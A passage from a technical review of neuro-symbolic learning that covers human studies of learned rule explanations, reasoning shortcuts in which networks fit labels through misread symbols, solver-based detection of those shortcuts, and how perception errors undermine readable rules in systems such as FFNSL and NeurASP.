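The formula compares people's answers with the truth, so it measures both whether the rules are correct and whether people can follow them. Someone who perfectly followed the faulty card program, in which the highest card wins regardless of suit, would often name the wrong winner. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Muggleton, Ai and colleagues, because their rules were correct and their data contained no errors.

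In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues ran Michie's test with 43 students who knew Prolog. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem about which reactions are "exothermic". Metagol, an ILP system, learned the correct rules from a few examples. One group of 22 students first tried to find the rules from the same examples, and only one student succeeded.

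The other 21 students in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice could explain part of this improvement, since they took two similar tests. But a second group, which saw the rules straight away and took only one test, averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 points (a little more than one standard deviation) above the first group's average from examples alone.

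This is good evidence that people can use a rule they could not have discovered. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because the students had to apply the rules, not judge whether they were true. The chemistry problem was also invented, so they had no prior knowledge that could make them doubt a rule.

### When explanations made players worse

Ai and colleagues found both benefit and harm from explanations in a single game. They started with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but three trials with students, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

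An ILP system called MIPlain learned a strategy for winning in one, two or three moves. The strategy used "pairs", meaning two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. The researchers turned the learned rules into text and pictures so that the players did not have to read a logic program.

All players answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, but only one group saw explanations of why. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 online workers, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low.

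| Moves needed to win | Learned strategy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make the winning move | None found |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence for benefit. A common correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it.

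Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. To help people, an explanation has to be short enough to learn, and using it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

They estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind while applying the rules. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and nine for its cells. Working out a single move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer with the old and new boards, and 1 for confirming it. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort on this measure, because a player has to look for the winning move anyway. The two-move rule does save effort, because the player counts pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies.

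The three-move strategy also saves effort, but Ai and colleagues argue that it is too long to learn. They assume that people search through possible rule sets much as a learning program does. Under their formula, each additional rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32, from about a million for four rules to 34 billion for seven. They put the limit at two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students, based on the strategies that players could describe in writing. The three-move strategy needs seven rules, and a player who remembers only some of them may choose worse moves than one who never saw the strategy.

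This account is plausible but not well tested. The limits come from the same experiments they are meant to explain. Three-move positions also need longer rules and are harder in themselves. The explanations may also have distracted players from the examples. A better test would vary the length of an explanation while keeping the positions the same.

People could play better without being able to state the strategy. Among online workers who had seen explanations, only 2 of 37 written descriptions of two-move wins met the researchers' standard for high quality, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. Nobody in either group gave a high-quality description of a three-move win.

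### Does the order of teaching matter?

A long strategy might be easier to learn in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two related skills: merging two ordered rows of fruit into one, and sorting an unordered row by weight. Participants could not see the weights and had to compare the fruits two at a time on a balance. Some learned merging first and others learned sorting first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned.

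The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill.

Timing may explain part of the benefit of learning merging first. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are difficult to rule out.

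Ai and colleagues also compared people's weighings with standard sorting algorithms. Among those who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method that repeatedly divides the items into lighter and heavier groups, rose from 7 to 13 out of 20. Ai and colleagues see this as a benefit of combining the explanations with the right order. But among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort, another efficient method, also rose, from 2 to 9 out of 20. In the group with explanations, answers that resembled quicksort averaged 0.83 out of 1, higher than the group's other answers. However, in the group that learned sorting first without explanations, answers that resembled insertion sort, a simpler method, averaged 0.88.

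### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also prefer a rule for reasons unrelated to how well they can use it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) asked 258 online workers which of two rules was more plausible. The two rules differed in length but were usually about equally accurate. In one pair, a short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odour, while a longer one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

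People showed no general preference for short rules across the 1,002 answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that people favoured longer rules, the correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films.

One possible reason is that people misunderstand "and". In a rule, each condition added with "and" narrows the set of cases, but "friends and colleagues" normally means everyone in either group. When the researchers admitted only people who passed a test of the logical meaning, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

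People also took into account how often a rule was right, but ignored how many cases it covered. In one pair of rules about films, the first was right for 52% of 995 films and the second for 53% of 55 films. The second percentage is much less reliable because it comes from so few films. Across the film rules, people found rules with higher percentages more plausible (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. A rule that fits a handful of misread examples could therefore look as convincing as one with much more support.

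Earlier studies reviewed by Fürnkranz and colleagues found advantages for both smaller and larger models. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when they used larger models. In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson found that students considered larger models easier to understand for data about employment, a familiar subject, but harder for data about contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected some learned rules as too short. These findings are compatible because a long rule can persuade people and still be hard to apply.

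### When the explanation itself may be wrong

Several studies from 2025 come closer to testing how people use rules from an imperfect system. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) used learned logical descriptions to explain when a question-answering system succeeds. ChatGPT translated the descriptions into ordinary language, and participants predicted whether the system would answer each of 20 questions correctly. The majority was right for 16 of them. This is promising, but the researchers had chosen only questions for which the learned description was correct. The result is also a majority vote, and it is not compared with the performance of people who saw only examples. Some mistakes arose because ChatGPT's wording did not quite match the logic, so translating a rule to make it readable can also change its meaning.

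*VisionLogic* (2025) tested explanations that used boxes to mark the parts of each picture relevant to an image classifier's decision. Participants studied 30 images with the explanations and the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without help. This tests whether people can predict what the classifier will do, even when it is wrong. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) had participants rate an AI that judged whether scenes, such as a person walking on railway tracks, were dangerous. The study varied whether the concepts shown to participants were precise, too general, wrong or irrelevant. The ratings can show whether people object to a wrong concept, but not whether seeing concepts helps them make better decisions.

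None of these experiments tested people on rules that a program like ILASP had learned from misread images, which is the case that matters most for FFNSL. The results with correct rules may not hold for such rules. Ai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on a system even when its explanations were inaccurate.

An experiment on this case would need to score how well people predict the system's answer separately from how well they give the right answer. With the faulty card program, a reader who follows the rules more closely will get better at predicting the program's answers but may get worse at giving the right ones.

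## When do the symbols in a correct-looking rule mean something else?

A correct rule can mislead its reader, as the swapped hearts and spades in the card game showed. This can happen when a network learns its symbols only from final labels, because several ways of reading the images can lead to the same labels.

Marconato and colleagues give an example from driving. People supply the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network trains on dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go". If the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops at the right times, but the stated reason is false. If somebody then reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with a pedestrian in the road. A solver query like those in the audit section would not find the problem, because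 it could prove that the rules stop the car whenever the symbol `pedestrian` is true, but not that the symbol is true whenever a pedestrian is present.

### Shortcuts and joint shortcuts

Let s be the true symbols in an input, such as the digits in two images, and let α(s) be the symbols that the network outputs for them. Let h* be the correct rules. If people supply h* and only the network learns, α is a reasoning shortcut when

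h*(α(s)) = h*(s) for every s in the training data, but α(s) ≠ s for some s.

More training data of the same kind would not help, because a shortcut already gives the right label for all of it.

Systems such as NSIL, which alternates between training the network and searching for rules, also have to learn the rules h. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the definition to this case. When nobody has fixed the names of the symbols, a mere renaming should not count as an error. If the network calls every heart a spade and every spade a heart, and the learned rules make the same exchange, the system has learned the truth under different names. A pair (α, h) therefore has the intended meaning if α only reorders the symbols or renames their values one to one, and h reverses this before applying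 h*. The pair is a joint reasoning shortcut if

h(α(s)) = h*(s) for every s in the training data

but it does not have the intended meaning. The symbols may be wrong, or the rules, or both.

### Counting the alternatives

Bortolotti and colleagues study a task in which pairs of handwritten digits are labelled by whether their sum is odd or even. With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the possible symbol maps can be counted by hand. Suppose the training data contain all nine ordered pairs, and the same network classifies both images and always gives the same output for the same digit. There are then 3³ = 27 possible maps.

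With the parity rule fixed, a map fits the labels if it preserves the parity of every digit. It also fits if it reverses the parity of every digit, because two reversals cancel out in the sum. Six maps qualify:

| Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Intended |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Swaps 0 and 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Merges 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Merges 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Merges 0 and 2, reverses parity |
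| 1 | 2 | 1 | Merges 0 and 2, reverses parity |

The other five are reasoning shortcuts, and all of them give perfect labels.

Now let the system learn the rule as well, in the form of a truth table that assigns "odd" or "even" to each of the nine pairs of symbols. There are 2⁹ = 512 such tables. The network can't give 1 the same output as 0 or 2. If it read both 0 and 1 as "0", for instance, the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would look identical but need different labels. That leaves two cases:

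- The network gives the three digits three different outputs. It can do this in 6 ways, and the data then determine all nine entries of the table, so 6 pairs of map and table fit.
- The network gives 0 and 2 the same output and 1 another. It can do this in 6 ways too, but it now uses only two symbols. The data determine four entries and leave five free, so 2⁵ = 32 tables fit each map, which makes 192 pairs.

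Of the 198 pairs that fit, the first 6 are renamings of the truth and the other 192 are joint shortcuts. Swapping 0 and 2 is only a renaming here, but it counted as a shortcut under the fixed rule, where people had already decided what the names meant.

The 192 joint shortcuts reduce to 6 if we ignore table entries that the system never uses, because the 32 tables for each map differ only in those entries. Ignoring unused entries also shrinks the larger counts from Bortolotti and colleagues. For eight digits, they estimate about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones, but only 4.2 million joint ones without the unused entries. (Their counts are twice those from the method above, apparently because they also let the two digits swap places.) The unused entries don't affect any decision, but a person reading the table would see them.

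A language bias lowers the count by admitting fewer rules:

| Rules for "odd" that the language bias admits | Pairs that fit | Renamings of the truth | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any truth table | 198 | 6 | 192 |
| Any table that ignores the order of the symbols | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| "The sum is odd" or "the symbols differ" | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Only "the sum is odd" | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Only "the symbols differ" | 6 | 0 | 6 |

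In the last row, the language bias excludes the true rule, yet the system can still get every label right by reading 0 and 2 as the same symbol. Whoever writes the language bias therefore can't assume from perfect label accuracy that it allows the true rule.

A preference for short rules can make matters worse. Suppose that the background knowledge defines `even` but not the parity of a sum. The true program then needs two rules:

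```
odd :- digit(1,X), digit(2,Y), even(X), not even(Y).
odd :- digit(1,X), digit(2,Y), not even(X), even(Y).
```

If the network merges 0 and 2, a single shorter rule is enough:

```
odd :- digit(1,X), digit(2,Y), X != Y.
```

An auditor could at least see that this rule is false for real digits, since 0 and 2 differ but have an even sum. If the digits were merged in the same way under the true parity rule, the auditor would see nothing suspicious in the rule.

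### When labels are enough

Changing the label from the parity of the sum to the sum itself removes all the shortcuts. If both images show the digit d, the label is 2d, so a network that reads d as anything else gets the sum wrong. If the rule is a free truth table, the network can only rename the digits. It can't give two different digits the same symbol, because one table entry would then have to hold both of their doubles.

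Marconato and colleagues review a general form of this test, due to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It applies when one network reads every image separately and people supply the rules. The rules pass if they give different labels to any two inputs that each repeat a single symbol, such as (3, 3) and (7, 7). Parity fails, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both even. When the rules pass, low label error implies low symbol error, but with two images the symbol error can be on the order of the square root of the label error, so 1% wrong labels could go with roughly 10% wrong symbols.

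For learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem, meaning a result about when the data leave only one answer. It starts from deterministic joint shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same output for the same true symbols, as in the count above. If a task has none of these, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended meaning. This also excludes networks that waver between several outputs, so a finite count settles a question about infinitely many possible networks. The proof relies on three assumptions:

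- Each input determines its true symbols, so no image could be either a 1 or a 7.
- The true symbols determine the label.
- A model gains nothing by hedging between symbols that lead to different labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call this extremality.

Without the third assumption, a network could fit the labels by spreading its probability over several symbols, even if no definite choice of symbols would fit them. The original version of the assumption allows spreading probability to do as well as the better of the two definite choices, but Marconato and colleagues now require it to do strictly worse.

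The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to learn any symbol map, and training that reaches the best possible fit. It gives no guarantee if even one joint shortcut remains.

### What trained models learned

To see whether shortcuts occur in practice, Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on digit addition and sum parity, using all ten digits and no symbol labels. DeepProbLog, which combines a network with probabilistic logic, received the correct rule, while the other five had to learn it. Deep Symbolic Learning stores its rule as a truth table, and DPL* is a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning with a different logic. The bottleneck model gives a weight to each pair of symbols, the self-explaining network computes a score for each symbol, and bears* uses several networks with one learned rule.

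The learned symbols had no fixed names, so the researchers first matched them to the real digits as well as possible. They then tested each learned rule on the true digits, using the matched names. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: symbols | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: symbols | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
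| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On addition, most models recovered the digits and the rule. On parity, all the models predicted labels well, but no symbol score reached 0.5, and the rules did about as well as guessing between two labels.

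The symbol score was 0.07 because Deep Symbolic Learning and DPL* used only about two of their ten symbols. If a network reads every even digit as one symbol and every odd digit as another, each symbol can match only one of the five digits it covers. The two matched digits get an F1 of 1/3 each and the other eight get 0, for an average of 0.07. These models had apparently learned "even" and "odd" instead of digits. That is a sensible way to solve the task, but naming the symbols after digits would be misleading.

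The results for addition show how much the theorem depends on a near-perfect fit. The bottleneck model's training included a small term that encouraged it to use many symbols. Without that term, it still scored 0.98 on labels, but its symbol score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37, even though addition has no joint shortcuts. This is possibly because its rule layer receives probabilities instead of definite symbols, so the network can pass extra information through them.

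Shortcuts also appeared when logical rules sorted scenes of two to four coloured objects into three classes. Label scores were 0.99, symbol scores were at most 0.25, and the learned rules scored 0.01.

In a biased version of the parity task, the training data never paired an even first digit with an odd second digit. A model can fit these data by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. For the missing pairs, the subtraction gives −1, which is not a valid label. The researchers trained the bottleneck model on the biased data with and without two kinds of help: labels for the symbols, and examples that give the rule layer the true digits with the correct answer.

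| Help during training | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rule, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule examples only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Symbol labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Only the model with both kinds of help handled the unseen pairs. The rule examples apparently covered all 100 digit pairs, so they supplied the pairs that the biased image data lacked. That model's rule score still varied widely between runs.

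### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. In the three-digit example, labelled images of 0 and 2 are enough, because the network then has only one output left for 1. When Bortolotti and colleagues labelled two more digits at a time in the sum parity experiments, both the symbols and the rules improved. But symbol labels do not determine the rule when some combinations are missing, as the biased task showed. Even when people supply the rule, symbol labels are not always enough. Marconato and colleagues list them as preventing all shortcuts on the arithmetic tasks and synthetic scenes, but not on a dataset of real driving images.

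Training on several tasks that share symbols can also help, because one symbol map has to work for all of them. Marconato and colleagues give two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If these are the only data, 60 ways of reading the four digits give both sums. Adding a second label for whether the first digit is larger leaves 15. Using the product as the second label instead leaves four, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues write that this label leaves only the intended reading, but that takes all three labels together. The choice of tasks therefore matters more than their number, and someone still has to collect the extra labels.

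Other remedies need no extra labels. One is to process each object separately, so the network can't mix up information from different objects. For the rule "exactly one of two bits is 1", Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts when a network reads both bits at once, but only 1 when it reads each bit separately and in the same way. The remaining shortcut swaps 0 and 1. Bortolotti and colleagues processed objects separately in all their experiments, and this alone did not prevent shortcuts.

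Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the image from its outputs. This should make the network less likely to merge digits, since it would have to rebuild two different shapes from one symbol. Reconstruction can't prevent a swap, and it is hard to apply to complex images such as street scenes. Contrastive learning trains the network to assign the same symbols to altered versions of one image and different symbols to different images. The alterations have to preserve the image's meaning, and rotating a digit may change it.

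When the system also learns the rules, preventing merging should in theory help a lot, because if the network gives every digit its own output and the data contain every pair, only renamings are possible. On sum parity, however, neither reconstruction nor contrastive learning improved the symbols or the rules, even when combined with a term that spreads the outputs over all symbols. Contrastive learning did get the network to use more of its symbols, but a network can use all ten and still read some 2s as "0" and others as "6". The self-explaining network had this kind of problem, since it used all ten symbols but its symbol score was only 0.49. Reconstruction may have failed because the network could also output extra numbers meant for handwriting style, which could carry the digit's identity.

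Matching the symbols to real digits after training can undo a renaming, but it can't separate digits that the network has merged, so it doesn't replace these remedies.

If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are doubtful. The bears method trains several networks that all predict the labels well but differ in their symbols as much as possible. Symbols on which the networks disagree are suspect, and people can label those first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because separate networks may all learn the same simple shortcut.

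### Finding shortcuts with a solver

Since a shortcut is a symbol map that satisfies certain constraints, an answer-set solver can list them before any training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a method for this. Applied to the three-digit parity task with the rule fixed, it could look like this:

```
digit(0..2).
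1 {reads(D,S) : digit(S)} 1 :- digit(D).
:- reads(A,S), reads(B,T), (A+B+S+T) \ 2 = 1.
:- reads(0,0), reads(1,1), reads(2,2).
```

The second line chooses one output for each digit. The third rejects any map that changes the parity of a sum (`\ 2` gives the remainder after division by two). The last line excludes the intended map, so the five answer sets are the five shortcuts.

The method repairs the task by picking one shortcut, finding a digit that the shortcut misreads, and adding a constraint that forces the correct reading. Suppose the solver returns the map that reads both 0 and 2 as "0". Adding `:- not reads(2,2).` removes this map and three others. The only remaining shortcut reads 0 as "2", and `:- not reads(0,0).` removes it. The network must also obey these constraints. In practice, somebody has to label images of 2 and 0, so the method identifies which digits are worth labeling.

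Checking only whether two symbols can swap places can miss changes that involve more symbols. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, where each has to be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. All three can shift by one, even though no two can swap places.

The solver found shortcuts in all eight benchmark tasks it was tested on. It took about half a second or less per task, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. Requiring a one-to-one match between digits and symbols removed every shortcut in two of the tasks. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) uses the same kind of requirement during training.

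Without that requirement, the repair method succeeded on six tasks. The digit tasks needed only one or two added constraints, but one driving task needed 21, one for each output. A version that picked constraints at random usually repaired a seventh task, and neither version repaired the other driving task. Takemura and colleagues used two to eight synthetic examples for each task without digits, so real training data might rule out more shortcuts. They also prove that finding the smallest repair from a given list of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

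The method assumes that people know the correct rules and the intended symbols. If the system had to learn the rules, the solver would have to search pairs of symbol maps and hypotheses. That is feasible for three digits, but the card game has 52 symbols and 2⁹⁶ hypotheses.

### What this means for answer-set rule learners

Bortolotti and colleagues did not use ILASP, FastLAS or NSIL in their experiments, but the counting argument still applies to these systems because it depends only on which symbols and rules fit the labels. A language bias can only remove combinations of symbols and rules. If a task has no joint shortcuts when the learner can choose any truth table, it has none when the learner chooses from fewer rules. This holds only if the hypothesis explains every example, so it does not cover a learner that accepts penalties for leaving some unexplained.

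NSIL's good results on digits came from tasks where shortcuts are unlikely. Addition has none, and E9P also passes the test for a fixed rule, because a repeated digit gives a different label for each of the ten digits. In the Hitting Set problem, however, renaming all the elements consistently leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged, so the labels don't determine which symbol belongs to which kind of image. The most direct evidence of shortcuts in an answer-set system is Rader and Russo's test of NeurASP with cards that share a value. The network got nearly every total right but misread a third of the cards. People had supplied the rules in that test, so it demonstrates ordinary shortcuts, not joint ones.

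FFNSL and NeSyGPT avoid much of the problem because their networks learn from labelled symbols, though the networks can still misread images consistently after a distribution shift. Even if every symbol is right, the rules can be wrong. In the biased parity task, a single rule, "odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even", could explain all the training data. It is shorter than the true two-rule program, so ILASP would prefer it if the background knowledge allowed no better rule. The rule would fail on every unseen pair.

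Labelling playing cards takes little work, but labelling scenes like those in CLEVR-Hans takes a lot, although partial labelling may be enough for some rules. Tiwari and colleagues labelled 15% of the images for one network, and Popper found three kinds of rule without error using that network. Teams that train without symbol labels still need a few labelled images of each symbol to check whether the network has merged or swapped symbols.

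## What does a readable rule tell us when perception errs on a single case?

A readable rule shows which decision follows from the symbols, but not whether the network identified those symbols correctly. During learning, correct examples can outweigh scattered misreadings, as in Tiwari and colleagues' work, where Popper found correct rules despite misread colours. When a finished system evaluates one new scene, it has no other examples to compensate for a wrong colour.

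### How errors add up

FFNSL's Sudoku task shows how quickly small error rates accumulate. On ordinary handwritten digits, Cunnington and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.27% for the softmax network and 98.61% for EDL-GEN, the network designed to express uncertainty. Suppose that a 9×9 grid has 30 filled cells and that the errors are independent. The chance of reading the whole grid correctly is then

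0.9927³⁰ ≈ 80% with the softmax network

0.9861³⁰ ≈ 66% with EDL-GEN

In an invalid grid, the repeated digit usually involves two cells, and if the network reads those two correctly, the rules will reject the grid however badly it reads the other 28. A misreading is more likely to change the verdict on a valid grid. Each cell shares a row, column or block with 20 others, of which about seven are filled on average. Those seven hold roughly five of the eight digits that the network could wrongly output, so a random misreading creates a false repeat about 60% of the time. On this estimate, the correct rules would reject about 12% of valid grids with the softmax network and 22% with EDL-GEN, but they would accept fewer than 3% of invalid grids with either.

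When no digits were rotated, FFNSL learned correct rules with both networks, but the whole system was more accurate with the softmax network. Cunnington and colleagues attribute this to the networks' difference in digit accuracy, since one misread digit can be enough to make the system misjudge a grid.

### How FFNSL did on whole cases

The rules for the card game stayed accurate until about 90% of the training tricks contained unfamiliar cards. But when Cunnington and colleagues put the same share of unfamiliar cards into the test tricks, the whole system's accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as that share grew. One would expect this if the rules are correct and the network reads some decks badly, because overall accuracy is then a weighted average of high accuracy on ordinary tricks and low accuracy on tricks with unfamiliar cards.

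On the adversarial Batman deck, FFNSL fell below the baselines trained on the same number of tricks once more than about 80% of tricks were shifted. Those baselines had learned very little and mostly answered "player 1", which was right for 38.6% of the test tricks. If FFNSL judged nearly all the ordinary tricks correctly, its overall accuracy of about 40% at that point means it got only about a quarter of the shifted ones right, no better than picking one of the four players at random. Someone who read the rules learned at 80% shift would have found little or nothing wrong with them.

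FFNSL did better where the network could still recognise more of the cards. On the plain Batman deck, it beat the same baselines at every level of shift. In the indoor scene task, FFNSL learned more accurate rules than the baselines, but the whole system was only about as accurate as the best baseline.

### A clear explanation of the wrong trick

Take the trick with the ten of hearts, jack of hearts, four of clubs and eight of spades, which player 2 wins. Suppose the network reads player 2's card as the jack of diamonds. From the correct rules, a person could derive this explanation:

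- Player 2 loses because diamonds are not hearts.
- Player 3 loses because clubs are not hearts.
- Player 4 loses because spades are not hearts.
- Nobody holds a higher heart than player 1's ten, so player 1 wins.

Every step follows from the rules, and the explanation is faithful to what the solver did. It is also false, because player 2 holds a heart. Anyone who can see the cards will notice the error, but a reader who has only the explanation has no reason to doubt it.

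A correct decision can come with a false explanation too. If the network reads player 3's four of clubs as the four of hearts, the system still names player 2 as the winner, but it explains that player 3 lost by playing a low heart, when player 3 didn't follow suit. Measuring how often the system names the right winner would not reveal this mistake, but the mistake would matter to someone who used the explanations to check whether players had followed suit.

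### What a proof about the rules covers

A solver can prove that the correct card program names exactly one winner in every possible deal. The proof assumes that no card appears twice, as in a real deck, but the network may read two different cards as the same one. If it reads both player 1's ten and player 2's jack as the king of hearts, neither card outranks the other, and the program names two winners. Such errors are realistic because the softmax network often misread cards as kings on the hardest deck.

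Other properties can hold for the symbols but fail for the cards. The correct program never names a winner whose suit differs from player 1's. If player 1 plays a heart and the network reads player 4's eight of spades as the ace of hearts, the program names player 4 the winner. The proof is still valid because the symbol is a heart, but the winning card is actually a spade.

If a property holds for every combination of symbols that can really occur, the chance that a decision violates it is at most the chance that the network misread something. For the 30-digit grids, this limit is 20% with the softmax network and 34% with EDL-GEN. The actual rate would be lower because many misreadings don't cause a violation.

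The same condition applies to safety rules for robots. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026), people write the rules in logic, and a network learns to estimate from images how true each predicate is. An engineer can read and check the rules, but whether they prevent an accident also depends on the learned predicates. These can have unintended meanings if the network learned them only from labels for whole rules.

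### Finding and correcting a misreading

Keeping perception separate from the rules makes errors easier to trace. After a wrong decision, a person can enter the true symbols and run the rules again. If the answer is right, a misreading caused the failure, and correcting one symbol at a time shows which misreading mattered. If the answer is still wrong, the rules are at fault, though the network may have misread something as well.

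Cunnington and colleagues used the same idea to compare whole systems. FFNSL did better with EDL-GEN than with softmax on both Batman decks, but for different reasons. On the plain deck, EDL-GEN recognised more of the test cards. On the adversarial deck, the two networks recognised the same number, so the advantage came mainly from better rules.

A person can also correct a single decision without retraining anything. Changing `card(2,j,d)` to `card(2,j,h)` makes the solver return player 2 as the winner. This correction doesn't change the network, which may make the same mistake on the next trick.

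How much a person has to check depends on the decision. If the system calls a Sudoku grid invalid, a trace can show which two cells clash, and a person can look at those two images to see whether the clash is real. A grid is valid only if no cells clash, so to confirm a verdict of "valid", a person would have to check all 30 digits.

Some misreadings produce impossible combinations, which a constraint can reject automatically. A rule against duplicate cards would catch the two kings of hearts but miss most other errors. If the network misreads one card at random, the wrong reading matches one of the other three cards only about 6% of the time.

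The rules of Sudoku are a stronger constraint, which NeurASP can use to correct misread digits. *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (Yang, 2020) gives the example of a digit that looks like either a 1 or a 2, which can't be a 1 if its row already has another 1. This inference works for solving a puzzle because the solver can assume the puzzle is valid. It would be wrong in FFNSL's task, where the system has to determine whether the grid is valid, so a repeated digit may really be there.

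### Carrying confidence through the rules

FFNSL uses the network's confidence to set penalties during learning, but it applies the finished rules only to the most likely symbols. NeurASP instead keeps the other possible readings and works out what each would imply.

Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to its reading of three cards in the example trick, but gives player 3's card a 0.80 probability of being the four of clubs and a 0.20 probability of being the queen of hearts. Player 2 then wins with probability 0.80 and player 3 with probability 0.20. Uncertainty that doesn't affect who wins, such as between the two black fours, would leave player 2's probability at 1.

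Two robotics papers from 2026 apply this idea to vision-language models. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, describe a kitchen robot that has to put groceries away. It asks the model whether each shelf is clear and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the model's output. The model is 60% confident that the top shelf is clear and 95% confident about the bottom shelf. If the two are independent, there are four possible states:

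| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.57 |
| Blocked | Clear | 0.38 |
| Clear | Blocked | 0.03 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 0.02 |

A robot that keeps only the most likely state may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a jar it hasn't seen. Azran and Keren's method adds states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the two most likely states. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so the robot should put the milk there.

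The number of states doubles with each added fact, so the method doesn't list them all. It starts with the most likely state and explores others by changing one fact at a time. It also discards states that the task rules out, such as those with the milk in two places at once. Azran and Keren report that using the resulting set of states made plans safer and more successful.

In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) look for a plan that works in every state they keep. They also let the model answer "null" when an image contains too little evidence, and treat that answer as a probability of 0.5. This helps, for example, when a robot has to fetch a bowl from a closed cabinet. If the model must answer yes or no, the robot may keep planning to go to a bowl it can't see. In simulated households, their method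 completed more tasks than one that kept only one state.

Both methods depend on accurate confidences. If the model is 95% confident that the bottom shelf is clear but is right in only 70% of such cases, the robot will hit something in 30% of them, even though its plan looked safe. Both methods also treat errors about different facts as independent. Azran and Keren acknowledge that this is probably false, since glare or a bad camera angle can affect several answers at once.

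People supplied the logical descriptions of the robots' actions in these two papers. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, instead had Popper learn rules for building towers of blocks. One learned rule puts stone blocks at the lowest level:

```
target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z).
```

Another is recursive and describes towers of any height. Popper needed 243 demonstrations on average to learn the complete set, or 77 when the researchers chose informative ones by hand.

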